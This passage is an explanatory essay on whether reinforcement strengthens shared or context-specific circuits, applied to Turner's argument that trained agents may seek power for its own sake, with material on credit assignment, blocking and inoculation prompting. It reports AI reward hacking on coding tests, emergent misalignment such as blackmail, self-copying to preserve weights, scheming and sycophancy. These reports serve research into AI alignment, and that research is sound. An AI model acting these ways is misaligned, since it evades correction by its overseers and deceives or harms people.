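# Does reinforcement strengthen one shared representation or many context-specific copies?

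## The question and the argument that depends on it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever it did before a high score becomes more likely. Developers use the method to train programs that play games and, increasingly, to turn language models into agents that write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. They usually train such an agent on many kinds of tasks, and some rules of thumb, such as getting more resources while they are easy to get, lead to high scores in most of them.

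How a trained system stores a rule like that is an open question. It might keep a single copy and use it everywhere, keep a separate copy for each kind of task, or do something in between. The system's behaviour during training isn't enough to tell which, because all of these can produce the same actions there. The difference shows when the system enters a new situation. The strength of an argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, also depends on how the rule is stored. He argues that AI agents may come to seek power for its own sake because so many of their tasks reward it.

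### Networks and reinforcement

A neural network takes in numbers that describe a situation, such as the prices in a market or the words of a request, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer gives a probability for each available action. Training changes the weights. The numbers in the middle layers are the network's internal activity, and researchers can often match patterns in it to things in the world. A feature is a direction or unit in that activity that represents a property of the input or of the planned action, such as "this is cheap". A circuit is a set of connected features and weights that carries out one piece of computation. The readout is the set of weights that turns a feature into an action.

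The smallest useful case has one feature and one weight. An agent in situation x can either acquire more of some resource or leave it. Let f(x) be the activity of a feature that is large when resources are cheap, and w the readout weight. The network computes a score z = w · f(x), and a standard function squeezes z into a probability π of acquiring. If the agent does acquire, the training algorithm changes the weight by

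Δw = η · A · (1 − π) · f(x)

Here η is a small step size, and A measures how much better than expected the outcome was. The factor (1 − π) shrinks the step when the agent would nearly always have acted that way. Researchers call rules of this type policy gradients.

To find A, the algorithm compares the return it predicted with the actual return, which is the sum of the rewards that followed the action. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the return at step t as r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) and so on, where γ is a discount on later rewards. Developers who train language models usually give a single reward at the end of a task, and then every action in the task has the same return. In a game the agent won, an early purchase has the same return as the winning move, whether or not the purchase helped.

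The factor f(x) matters most for the question of copies, because the weight that reads a feature does not change if the feature was inactive when the agent acted. Turner therefore describes reward as chiseling grooves into a network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and warns against treating it as a goal that the network must end up pursuing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among such computations, uses his example of an AI that tidies. Some circuit makes the AI more likely to grab trash when it sees some. If grabbing the trash brings reward, training strengthens that circuit, even if the AI has no concept of reward.

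### One agent in three contexts

Suppose engineers train one agent, with one network, in three contexts, or kinds of training situation: a trading game, the scheduling of computing jobs, and a strategy game. In the trading game, the agent earns reward for profit and learns to buy goods when the price dips. In scheduling, it earns reward for jobs that finish on time and learns to reserve processors when few others want them. In the strategy game, it earns reward for winning and learns to occupy mines before a rival defends them. The same heuristic, or learned rule of thumb, describes all three habits: acquire more resources when they are easy to get.

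The tendency to acquire things could be one shared circuit inside the network. A single feature f would respond to cheap goods, idle processors and undefended mines, and a single weight w would connect it to acquiring, so that z = w · f(x) in every context. A profitable purchase in the trading game would then raise w and make the agent more likely to reserve processors and occupy mines as well.

Or the network could hold context-specific copies. It then has three detectors, each silent outside its own context, and three weights:

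z = w₁ · f₁(x) + w₂ · f₂(x) + w₃ · f₃(x)

with 1 for trading, 2 for scheduling and 3 for strategy. By the update rule above, profit in the trading game changes w₁ and leaves w₂ and w₃ where they were.

A less obvious possibility combines a shared concept with local readouts. The network has one general feature for cheap resources but connects it to action separately in each context:

z = (w₁ · g₁ + w₂ · g₂ + w₃ · g₃) · f(x)

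Each g is a signal that equals 1 in its own context and 0 elsewhere. The representation of "cheap resource" is shared across contexts, as in the shared circuit, but the tendency to act on it is specific to each context, as in the copies.

Real networks seldom fit either case exactly, and partial overlap is probably common. One circuit might serve trading and scheduling, which both involve prices and queues, while another serves the strategy game. Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to combinations of properties, serving several contexts but not all.

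A network may contain redundant copies of the heuristic, meaning several circuits that each implement it in all contexts, so finding several copies does not show that any of them is local. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by ablation, which means switching a component off and observing what changes. If they ablate one redundant copy, the agent acquires a little less in all three contexts, or just as much if the other copies make up the loss. Ablating a local copy for trading makes the agent stop buying goods, but it still reserves processors as before.

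Now the engineers give the agent a fourth job, answering a charity's letters. It also has the login to the charity's cloud-computing account, where processor time is on sale for half price, but the agent doesn't need any of that time to answer the letters.

| Arrangement | What reward in the trading game changes elsewhere | What happens in the charity's office |
|---|---|---|
| One shared circuit | Acquisition in scheduling and strategy rises too | The trained push to acquire is present from the first day |
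| Redundant copies | The same | The same |
| Context-specific copies | Nothing | No trained push; the agent falls back on whatever it did before this training |
| Shared concept, local readouts | Little, beyond perhaps a sharper concept | The network's activity registers a bargain, but nothing links it to buying; a little reward here could add the link quickly |
| Partial overlap | Scheduling changes, strategy does not | The agent buys if the cloud account resembles job scheduling closely enough |

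These are tendencies, because a circuit common to three training contexts may still fail to respond in a fourth if its feature detects something the three happened to share, such as a visible price. A copy that seems specific to scheduling may also activate in the charity's office, because a cloud account looks like a scheduling problem. The safety debate concerns context-general values, which are learned tendencies to pursue something in any situation, including ones that training never contained. A shared circuit is the most likely of these arrangements to amount to such a value, but it does not always do so.

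### Turner's argument, premise by premise

The argument grew out of shard theory, an account of how values form that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, describes values as influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward centre responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet the friend. The smallest such unit is a subshard, a single simple circuit. The overview *Shard Theory* gives the example of a circuit that reaches for a red disk, in a learner that likes lollipops. Subshards chain together, which widens the set of situations that activate them. If crying happens to bring the lollipop within reach,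 reinforcement strengthens the crying along with the eating. Values can therefore grow broader under the theory, but they start as reactions to particular contexts, so a general desire for power needs an explanation.

Turner's explanation runs as follows.

1. People will set up AI systems to get tasks done autonomously and reliably.
2. Doing so will reinforce, and generalise, whatever behaviour reliably gets tasks done.
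3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will do those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The circuits that emerge will probably favour power for the AI's own sake, and not merely for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In another version of the argument, he gives the last premise and the conclusion only "a decent chance".

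The claims about how people will use AI, and about how often tasks call for power, concern behaviour, so a reader can accept them all under any arrangement in the table. The argument depends on general circuits in its use of the word "generalise" and in the step from repeated reinforcement to a circuit that favours power as such. Suppose the agent made a thousand rewarded acquisitions in each of its three contexts. If the contexts share a circuit, training has strengthened that circuit three thousand times, and it responds to resources in general. If each context has its own copy, training has strengthened three separate habits (buying goods in one game, reserving processors and occupying mines) a thousand times each. The recorded behaviour is the same in both cases, but the second network has not formed a general preference for power.

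Turner gives examples on both sides of this line. In his weak case, an agent reserves more computing power than it needs, bargains too hard, and diverts a little money to its own Bitcoin wallet. He says most of this is closer to a statistical bias than to a drive, and a local copy could produce the over-reserving without help from any other context. In his strong case, an agent copies itself to another machine "just in case" something happens to its original weights. Unless training included that situation, the tendency to do this has to come from elsewhere in the agent's experience, and local copies would not carry it over.

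Turner's conclusion requires the whole path from recognising a resource to acquiring it to be general, so a general concept of resources is not enough. Suppose researchers find a single feature that responds to cheap goods, idle processors and undefended mines. That feature could also feed a warning about overspending or a line in a report to the user. The agent acquires things because of the link from the feature to the action. If that link exists only as w₁, w₂ and w₃, each switched on in its own context, then the feature has no link to acquiring in the charity's office. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, include this link in their definition of a policy's internally represented goals. (A policy is the trained rule that maps situations to actions.) The policy must represent outcomes that its behaviour could influence, represent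 predictions about which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to choose actions that lead to some favoured outcomes. A shared concept of resources meets the first requirement but does not show that the policy meets the third. A general link to action is not enough either, because three local detectors could all feed one common "acquire" feature and an unfamiliar bargain would still activate none of them.

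Even a fully shared circuit would not complete the argument, because it might be general across contexts and still carry a condition such as "when the user's task calls for it". Turner notes that an agent that gathers power for itself and an agent that gathers power temporarily for the job take the same actions in training, so reward for those actions may strengthen either motive. He hopes for training signals computed from a network's internal activity, which could differ between the two motives even when the outcomes are the same.

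He applies the same reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Human raters approve of agreement in many kinds of conversation, so training reinforces it in those conversations. The parallel is helpful because sycophancy already exists, but the argument has the same gap. A chatbot that flatters people about both their poems and their politics may use one circuit for both or a separate circuit for each.

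Ngo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about goals. They write that many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training could consistently reinforce that goal. The correlation with reward need not be perfect, since a policy might learn the broad goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it isn't rewarded. They cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. In training, boxes outnumbered keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportion, the agent still competently collected keys, most of which were no longer useful. This shows that a habit of collecting a resource can persist after it stops being useful, but not that the habit is general, because the agent learned it in that same game, and a circuit specific to the game would have collected the useless keys just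 as well.

Their other example comes closer to supporting the argument. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French too. Ngo and colleagues suggest that it had learned a representation of obedience that holds across languages. In this case, the tendency to act carried over along with the concept. But French was not a very new context, since a language model has usually read a good deal of French before anyone trains it to follow instructions.

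### Is this ordinary instrumental usefulness?

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner had merely renamed instrumental convergence. This is the idea, long held by philosophers and AI researchers, that a capable agent will seek resources and survival whatever it ultimately wants, because they help with almost any goal. Branwen could see no difference between such drives and Turner's "intrinsic" ones. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in situations unlike their training without any larger plan behind it. Branwen answered that one should expect both from any flexible agent that handles many changing tasks. Branwen compared buying spare computing power to buying insurance or adding a check to new code. Such precautions are usually wasted but occasionally prevent a failure, and an agent that never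 took them would be a bad agent. Branwen also argued that circuits could seek power for its own sake and still serve other goals, since deliberation has to stop somewhere. Muscles "intrinsically desire" to fire when told to, but the movement is still a means to something else.

Turner replied, in another forum user's paraphrase, that Branwen had it backwards. In Turner's view, the subshards are pieces of an algorithm and have no desires. The agent as a whole intrinsically desires power, because it is built from circuits that push towards power without any plan that calls for it. He conceded that applying the word "prioritize" to circuits may have been misleading. Another commenter illustrated the difference with an agent for which seeking power has very often worked. Such an agent may seek power too much, even on a problem where power is no use.

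That suggestion gives the dispute some observable consequences. An agent that acquires resources only because it expects them to help will stop when it can tell that they will not. An agent with a general circuit for acquiring resources will tend to continue, and one with context-specific copies will start only in settings that resemble those it trained in. Branwen's point about insurance still limits what a test can show, since a modest reserve is often sensible under uncertainty. A test is informative when the agent demonstrably has the information that the extra resources are worthless and acquires them anyway. Ngo and colleagues touch on the same distinction in a note to their definition, where they point out that if "consistently" means pursuing an outcome even where it is not instrumentally useful, only goals held for their own sake qualify.

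### Why general patterns might win

Turner's premises do not explain why training should prefer a shared circuit to local ones. Redwood Research offers a reason in passing, in an essay about two kinds of AI that would perform well in training: fitness-seekers, which pursue reward or something close to it, and schemers, which perform well to keep influence for some later purpose. Both have a single goal that applies in all contexts, and Redwood suggests that training might favour such goals because patterns that apply widely get reinforced in more circumstances. It mentions regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a general preference for simplicity as alternative reasons. Turner had earlier made a similar observation about reward. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, both strengthen any reward-focused thinking, but only the mazes strengthen its maze skills.

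In the running example, the idea is that a general feature for cheap resources is active and reinforced in all three contexts, while a trading detector is reinforced in only one. The size of this advantage depends on how the algorithm divides credit when both features are active. The remark is a conjecture about goals, hedged with "might", and Redwood Research reports no experiment for it.

*The behavioral selection model* develops this reasoning by comparing one general motivation with a "kludge", a patchwork of motivations that together earn full reward. The kludge does badly in each new training environment that its patches don't cover. If the AI already has the information about which actions would score well there, reinforcement shifts influence towards whichever motivation uses that information. The paper defines a computation's influence as how much the AI's actions would have differed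 without it, across many contexts. Language models seem to learn similarly, since each text trains a model both to reproduce that text and to apply habits that predict many texts, and the general habits receive more updates overall.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* puts this in mathematical form. It sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that use some general pattern (thinking about how to obtain reward is the main example) and those that rely on local skill. If p is the probability of using the general pattern, s the average reward with it and l the average reward without it, the expected reward is

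p · s + (1 − p) · l

All three quantities change with training, and a gain in one environment spills over into others by an amount that the modeller sets. When the general pattern has an initial advantage (s greater than l) and spills over well, while local skills hardly spill over, adding environments speeds up the general pattern's growth and does little for its rivals. The general pattern takes over past a critical number of environments, which is higher if the pattern was rarer at the start. Simulations with up to 10,000 unequal environments gave the same qualitative result. According to a footnote, the model could equally describe instrumental power-seeking.

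The model assumes the spill-over, however. If the agent with three contexts already has a shared circuit, the model describes how that circuit would gain as engineers add a fourth and a fifth context. The model's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes to test them by training small language models in which experimenters can measure the transfer. One commenter countered that context-specific drives may make the best strategies in each context easier to find and learn.

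*The behavioral selection model* lists further reasons why a patchwork might persist. Context-specific heuristics need less computation than reasoning from a general goal. Developers may also use only a few reward functions. One motivation for each would then earn full reward, and training would not expose the lack of a general one. The essay cites a model studied by Anthropic researchers that pursued illegitimate ways of scoring well when it wrote code but behaved as intended in conversation.

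## How credit for a rewarded action is divided between shared and local features

Rewarding an agent for buying cheap goods in a trading game may strengthen both a general feature for cheap resources and a local feature that detects trading bargains. How much the reward strengthens each one determines how much of the habit the agent carries into a new context.

### One rewarded purchase

The earlier rule for a single weight is a special case of the policy gradient, whose general form is

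Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | x)

θ stands for all the network's weights, a for the action the agent took in situation x, and R for the return that followed. The baseline b is the algorithm's estimate of the return, so R − b is the quantity A from before. The last factor is a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much a small increase in that weight would have raised the log-probability of the action. A weight that had no influence on the action has a gradient of zero and does not change.

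Suppose the agent has a shared feature f and also local detectors f₁, f₂ and f₃ for trading, scheduling and strategy, so that

z = w · f + w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + w₃ · f₃

All four weights start at zero, so the agent acquires things half the time. A bargain appears in the trading game, which sets f and f₁ to 1 and leaves f₂ and f₃ at 0. The agent buys and earns a return of 1, compared with an expected return of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, w and w₁ each grow by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025, while w₂ and w₃ stay at zero because their features were 0. The agent's score is now 0.05 for the next trading bargain and 0.025 for an idle processor or an undefended mine, all of it from the shared weight.

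An active feature gains credit whether or not it had anything to do with the profit. For example, if the trading game's screen is always blue, a feature for blue gains credit, and loses it only if it is also active when buying turns out badly.

The baseline lets the agent learn to favour buying even when it doesn't buy. If it had left the goods alone and earned nothing, R − b would have been −0.5, and the rule would have made leaving less likely by raising w and w₁ by the same 0.025. The baseline also removes noise. Suppose buying earns 11 and leaving earns 10. Without a baseline, each purchase raises both weights by 0.55 and each refusal lowers them by 0.5, so they fluctuate while rising by an average of 0.025 per occasion. With a baseline of 10.5, they rise by exactly 0.025 every time.

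### The part that carries over

In that single step, credit was divided equally between the shared and local weights. Over several contexts the shared weight gets more of it, and the simplest model shows how much more. Suppose there are K contexts, each with its own local feature, and one shared feature that is active in all of them. Every active feature has the value 1, so the output in context k is the shared weight plus the local weight, w + w_k. All weights start at zero, and training moves the output in every context towards the same target T. A step in context k adds η · (T − w − w_k) to both w and w_k.

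The shared weight receives every one of these additions, and each local weight receives only those from its own context. At every moment, then, w equals the sum of all the local weights. If the contexts come up equally often, the local weights are equal too, which gives w = K · w_k. Training stops when w + w_k = T, and so

w_k = T / (K + 1) and w = T · K / (K + 1)

The shared weight ends with 75% of the strength with three contexts and 90% with nine. Only this shared part carries over to a new context, because the local features are inactive there. This gives Turner's argument some of the support it lacked, since the general tendency grows with the number of contexts even though the algorithm has no built-in bias toward generality.

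The policy gradient has no fixed target, so reward for acquiring would keep raising the score. The proportions still hold, because each step moves w and w_k by equal amounts. A context with 75% of the score can also show more than 75% of the behaviour. For example, if training has raised the score to 4 in the old contexts, the agent acquires on 98% of suitable occasions there. In a fourth context, where the score is 3, it acquires on 95%.

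Local cues may be stronger than shared ones, however. The trading game has price charts and its own vocabulary, and the network may represent these more strongly than the abstract property of being cheap. If the local feature has the value a and the shared one stays at 1, the local contribution is multiplied by a², because the local weight grows a times as fast and the network multiplies that weight by a when it computes the output. The ratio of shared to local contributions becomes K to a², and the shared fraction is K / (K + a²).

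| Strength of the local cue | 1 context | 3 contexts | 9 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the shared cue (a = 1) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Twice as strong (a = 2) | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| Three times as strong (a = 3) | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Several weak local cues have the same effect as one strong cue. If each of the three contexts has three local features of ordinary strength, the shared fraction falls from 75% to 50%. An agent therefore carries less of a habit into a new context when the contexts it learned in differ in many ways.

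### Blocking

The gap T − w − w_k shrinks as training succeeds, and policy gradient updates shrink in a similar way. When the agent buys half the time and the baseline is 0.5, a rewarded purchase moves the weights by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, before multiplying by the step size. Once the agent buys 99% of the time and the baseline is 0.99, the same purchase moves them by 0.01 × 0.01, which is 2,500 times less. The rare refusals still produce larger corrections, but the average update over both choices is about 25 times smaller than it was. A feature that becomes available late therefore receives little credit.

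Psychologists know this effect as blocking. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded a shock. He then presented the noise together with a light, again followed by a shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it, although rats that had met the light and the noise together from the start did fear the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule for the change in V_i, the strength of a cue's association with the shock:

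ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − ΣV)

Here α_i is the salience of the cue, β is a learning rate that depends on the shock, λ is the maximum strength the shock can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. All the cues share the error term λ − ΣV. Because the noise already predicts the shock, this error is near zero and the light gains almost no strength.

When cues are equally salient, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the shared cue the same fraction of the strength as the network does, K/(K+1) for K contexts. The fractions differ when salience is unequal, because salience only speeds up learning in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, while in the network it also multiplies the response afterwards. With three contexts and local cues three times as salient as the shared cue, the shared cue would have half of the strength under Rescorla–Wagner and a quarter in the network.

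Blocking makes the order of training matter. Suppose the engineers train the agent on trading until it reaches the target, then on scheduling, then on strategy. Trading leaves w and w₁ at half of T each. During scheduling, w and the local weight for scheduling split the remaining half, which brings w to three quarters of T. After strategy, w is seven eighths of T, compared with six eighths when the engineers mix the contexts. Order can also work against the shared feature. If the agent learns all three jobs through local detectors, and the network forms a general feature for cheap resources only afterwards, hardly any error is left to connect that feature to acquiring. The result would be a shared concept with local readouts, one of the arrangements that leave Turner's conclusion unsupported.

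Reinforcement learning in large language models can stop strengthening a behaviour once it reliably earns reward. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could pass by cheating. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Once every attempt in a group cheats successfully, none scores above the group average, so the advantages fall to nearly zero and the weights stop changing. They report that each run accumulates roughly one transition's worth of updates towards cheating, whether the switch to cheating happens early or late.

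### What the linear model leaves out

The derivation treats the features as fixed. It assumes that a feature for cheap resources exists and is active in every context, and it cannot explain where that feature would come from. Training a real network also changes its features. The network might build a shared detector, improve the three local ones, or merge two of them, and a model with fixed features cannot predict which. The derivation best describes a network whose internal features hardly change, such as a large pretrained one after light training. In deeper networks, the speed of learning along each pathway also affects how credit is divided.

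The model also assumes that the same response is rewarded in every context. Credit may go to the wrong shared feature, too. Most networks contain a constant term that is active in every situation and so fits the definition of a shared feature. If an agent only ever encounters bargains, the constant term and the feature for cheapness gain equal credit, and the agent partly learns to buy things at any price. The two gain different amounts of credit only if the agent also encounters cases where buying loses money.

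### Inoculation prompting as a test

Researchers can run an experiment like Kamin's on language models. They add an instruction to the training prompt that already calls for some behaviour, train the model on examples of that behaviour, and then remove the instruction. If the instruction accounts for the behaviour during training, the rest of the network should gain less credit for it. Developers hope to use this technique, called inoculation prompting, when training data teach something unwanted along with something useful.

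Most of the evidence comes from supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce fixed example answers and receives no reward. The update has the same form as the policy gradient, with the example answer in place of the chosen action and R − b set to 1. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. The model carried both habits over to general conversation. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. In a second test, half the examples were in Spanish and half in French, and the model fine-tuned without the instruction answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

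A two-stage experiment by the same group comes closest to Kamin's design. They first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in Spanish when its system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) gave its name as Bob, and in capitals when it gave its name as Alice. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers under one name or the other. The name Bob reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. The name Alice had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals, so the parallel with Kamin's noise and light is only partial.

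Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, tested whether the size of the effect follows the size of the gap. Their four settings involved code that passes only the visible test, flattery in maths tutoring, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and rude replies on Reddit. All used supervised training. For each candidate instruction they measured how strongly it brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it then prevented the model from learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. A mathematical sketch in the paper predicts this relationship:

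change without the prompt = k · (target level − level with the prompt before training)

The factor k measures how fully what the model learns with the prompt carries over when the prompt is absent. In a test on 32 combinations of traits, prompts and training data, k was usually close to 1. The formula resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and shares one of its odder predictions, that training should lower a trait below its starting point if the prompt brings out more of the trait than the training answers contain. The researchers saw a case of this. Blocking also extended to a related trait when an instruction to be playful prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be warm.

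Blocking does not explain all of that paper's results. The Qwen 2 base model followed none of the instructions to cheat on coding tests, so the instructions did not narrow the gap, yet they still worked as inoculation. The gap also cannot account for some effects of wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to teach a model to give malicious answers. The model scored 91.9 out of 100 for malice after ordinary training, but 31.5 after inoculation, in which each training example began with one of three prompts that asked for malice. The researchers also measured the cosine between the training signal's push on the model's internal activity and a direction that represents malice. It was 0.0122 without a prompt, 0.0023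 with the inoculation prompts and 0.0145 with neutral prompts. The inoculation prompts also raised the probability the model gave to the malicious answers, which is consistent with blocking. But when the researchers removed the part of the signal along the malice direction and used no prompts, the model still reached 89.6 by the end of a shorter run, so credit evidently goes to other directions too.

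### Learning that stays with the prompt

The linear model suggests a second way for inoculation to work. A sentence that appears in every training example is a cue that receives a share of the credit, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour, and removing the sentence removes that share. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven supervised setups to look for this effect. In one, a fixed irrelevant prompt partly or wholly confined some of the learned traits to conversations that contained it, but irrelevant prompts had no such effect in the Spanish-and-capitals setup. When the researchers reworded the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, the wanted trait usually reappeared in ordinary conversation, and in most setups the unwanted trait also became more common there.

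The formula for shared and local cues predicts roughly this result. A fixed sentence receives credit on every example. A sentence the model sees only once or twice receives almost none, so the credit goes to whatever the examples have in common. Grant and colleagues found the same tendency, since a larger set of prompts protected less. However, they found that irrelevant prompts confined the malice much less. After training with random or neutral sentences, the model kept 95% or more of the malice it would have learned without them.

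If training has tied the behaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. An inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character suppressed this in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Similarly worded prompts sometimes brought the persona back too, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives a suppressed behaviour more strongly when it puts the model into an internal state like the one it had in training, and that the similarity of these states predicts the effect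 better than the similarity of the texts. This evidence is correlational, but it is what one would expect if the trained readout weights act on internal features that several prompts can activate.

Results like this qualify the idea that credit shifts towards general features. The model learned the behaviour thoroughly, but much of it depended on a cue specific to training. In the running example, the equivalent would be an agent that acquires resources only when its instructions resemble those from the trading game.

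### Inoculation under reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the supervised experiments, the model trains on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in supervised training by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful if it had written the wrong trivia answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. A replication with two other models found that training on self-written answers clearly reduced the rate of harmful answers in one but not in the other.

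In their reinforcement experiment, Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable in this case. All the models they compared learned to cheat, but those trained without the message also became more willing to blackmail or frame people in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained with the message scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. One possible explanation is that the message changed which features were active when the update was applied. A model that cheats against its instructions may activate a general feature for wrongdoing, which the update then strengthens along with the other active features. When cheating is permitted, the general feature would be inactive, so the update would not strengthen it.

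The researchers also tried to give the model permission to cheat before reinforcement, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after reinforcement its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. What a model says about a behaviour is evidently a poor guide to which of its tendencies a reward will strengthen.

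Other reinforcement experiments found less benefit from inoculation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested it on coding tasks, and the trained models still cheated in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt at test time. They also lost most of the accuracy gain that reinforcement normally brings. Useful skills may have become tied to the training prompt along with the cheating, as wanted traits did in some of the supervised experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A reader pointed out that the prompt inviting the model to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment, which would contradict the other results. Golechha and colleagues replied that misalignment was too rare, and the error bars too wide, to say much either way.

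The policy gradient suggests one reason for the disagreement. In supervised training, the push towards a behaviour is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability of the behaviour. In reinforcement, the model must produce the behaviour before it can be rewarded, so the average push is proportional to π · (1 − π). A prompt that raises the chance of cheating from 1% to 50% therefore halves the supervised push but makes the reinforcement push about 25 times stronger. The prompt still leaves less to learn in total, because the model starts closer to reliable cheating, but it can also start the learning in a model that would otherwise have begun to cheat late or never.

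## Why shared pathways learn faster in deep networks

The model that gave a shared feature 75% of the credit had fixed features and a single layer of weights. In a deeper network, a feature reaches the output through several weights in a row, and the gradient of each weight depends on the size of the others. A pathway whose weights grow early therefore learns faster than the other pathways, and the gap between them widens.

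### How depth widens a lead

Suppose the agent again trains in trading, scheduling and strategy, but every pathway now has two weights. The shared pathway contributes v · u to the output in all three contexts, and the local pathway for context k contributes v_k · u_k in its own. Let e be the gap between the target and the current output. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the shared weights at the rates

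du/dt = v · e and dv/dt = u · e

and the local weights at a third of those rates, because each context comes up a third of the time:

du_k/dt = ⅓ · v_k · e and dv_k/dt = ⅓ · u_k · e

If both weights in each pathway start at the same value u₀, they stay equal, and each grows in proportion to its own size, like money earning compound interest. Since all the pathways face the same gap e, the two sizes obey an exact relation:

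u_k / u₀ = (u / u₀)^(1/3)

With a target of 1 and starting weights of 0.01, the shared weights grow about 100 times, while the local weights grow by the cube root of 100, or about 4.6 times. The shared pathway then supplies 99.8% of the output and the local pathway 0.2%. As in blocking, the cue learned first limits learning about the other, but here learning speed determines which cue comes first.

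Local pathways can learn faster than the shared one when local cues are strong. If the local feature has the value a and the shared feature stays at 1, the local weights grow at a/3 times the shared rate. The table shows how much of the output comes from the shared pathway at the end of training.

| Strength of the local cue (a) | One layer of weights | Two layers, starting weights of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
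| 1 | 75% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 43% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 16% | 3% |

In a two-layer network with three contexts, the shared pathway does nearly all of the learning when the local cue is clearly less than three times as strong as the shared one, and almost none when it is clearly more than three times as strong. The threshold is three because there are three contexts. Depth favours whichever pathway grows fastest, and being used in many contexts is only one of the things that can make a pathway grow fast.

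### Counting paths

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out this race for networks with many branching paths. Their model, the gated deep linear network, consists of layers of neurons joined by weight matrices, without the usual non-linear step. Each layer and each connection has a gate instead, a number that opens or closes it for a given input. The activity of layer v is

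h_v = g_v · Σ g_q · W_q · h_s(q)

where the sum runs over the connections q that lead into v, s(q) is the layer where q starts, W_q is its weight matrix, and the g's are gates. For any one setting of the gates, the output is a linear function of the input. Different inputs open different gates, however, so the network as a whole can compute functions that no linear network can, such as "one or the other but not both".

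A path is a chain of connections from an input layer to an output layer. Under gradient descent, the weights on a connection c change at the rate

τ · dW_c/dt = Σ (weights after c on path p)ᵀ · (error on path p) · (weights before c on path p)ᵀ

The sum runs over all paths p that pass through c, τ sets the speed of learning, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. The error on a path is the correlation between its input and its target, minus the part the network already accounts for, over the examples that open the path's gates. A connection on more paths has more terms in its sum. When the paths require the same change, these terms add up and the connection learns faster.

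Saxe and colleagues applied this to a routing task with M input domains and M output domains, and so M² possible routes. Each input domain has its own input weights, each output domain has its own output weights, and one hidden weight matrix connects them. On each example, the gates open one input domain and one output domain. The correct mapping from items to answers is the same on every route. In the running example, the input domains would be the screens where the agent sees goods, processors and mines, the output domains would be the controls it uses to get them, and the shared mapping would be "if it is cheap, acquire it".

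The network could solve the task with one hidden pathway for all M² routes, or with a dedicated pathway for each route, or with something in between. Let P be the number of routes that run through each hidden pathway. The equations then reduce to two for each independent component of the mapping, where B₁ is the component's strength in the input and output weights and B₂ its strength in the hidden weights:

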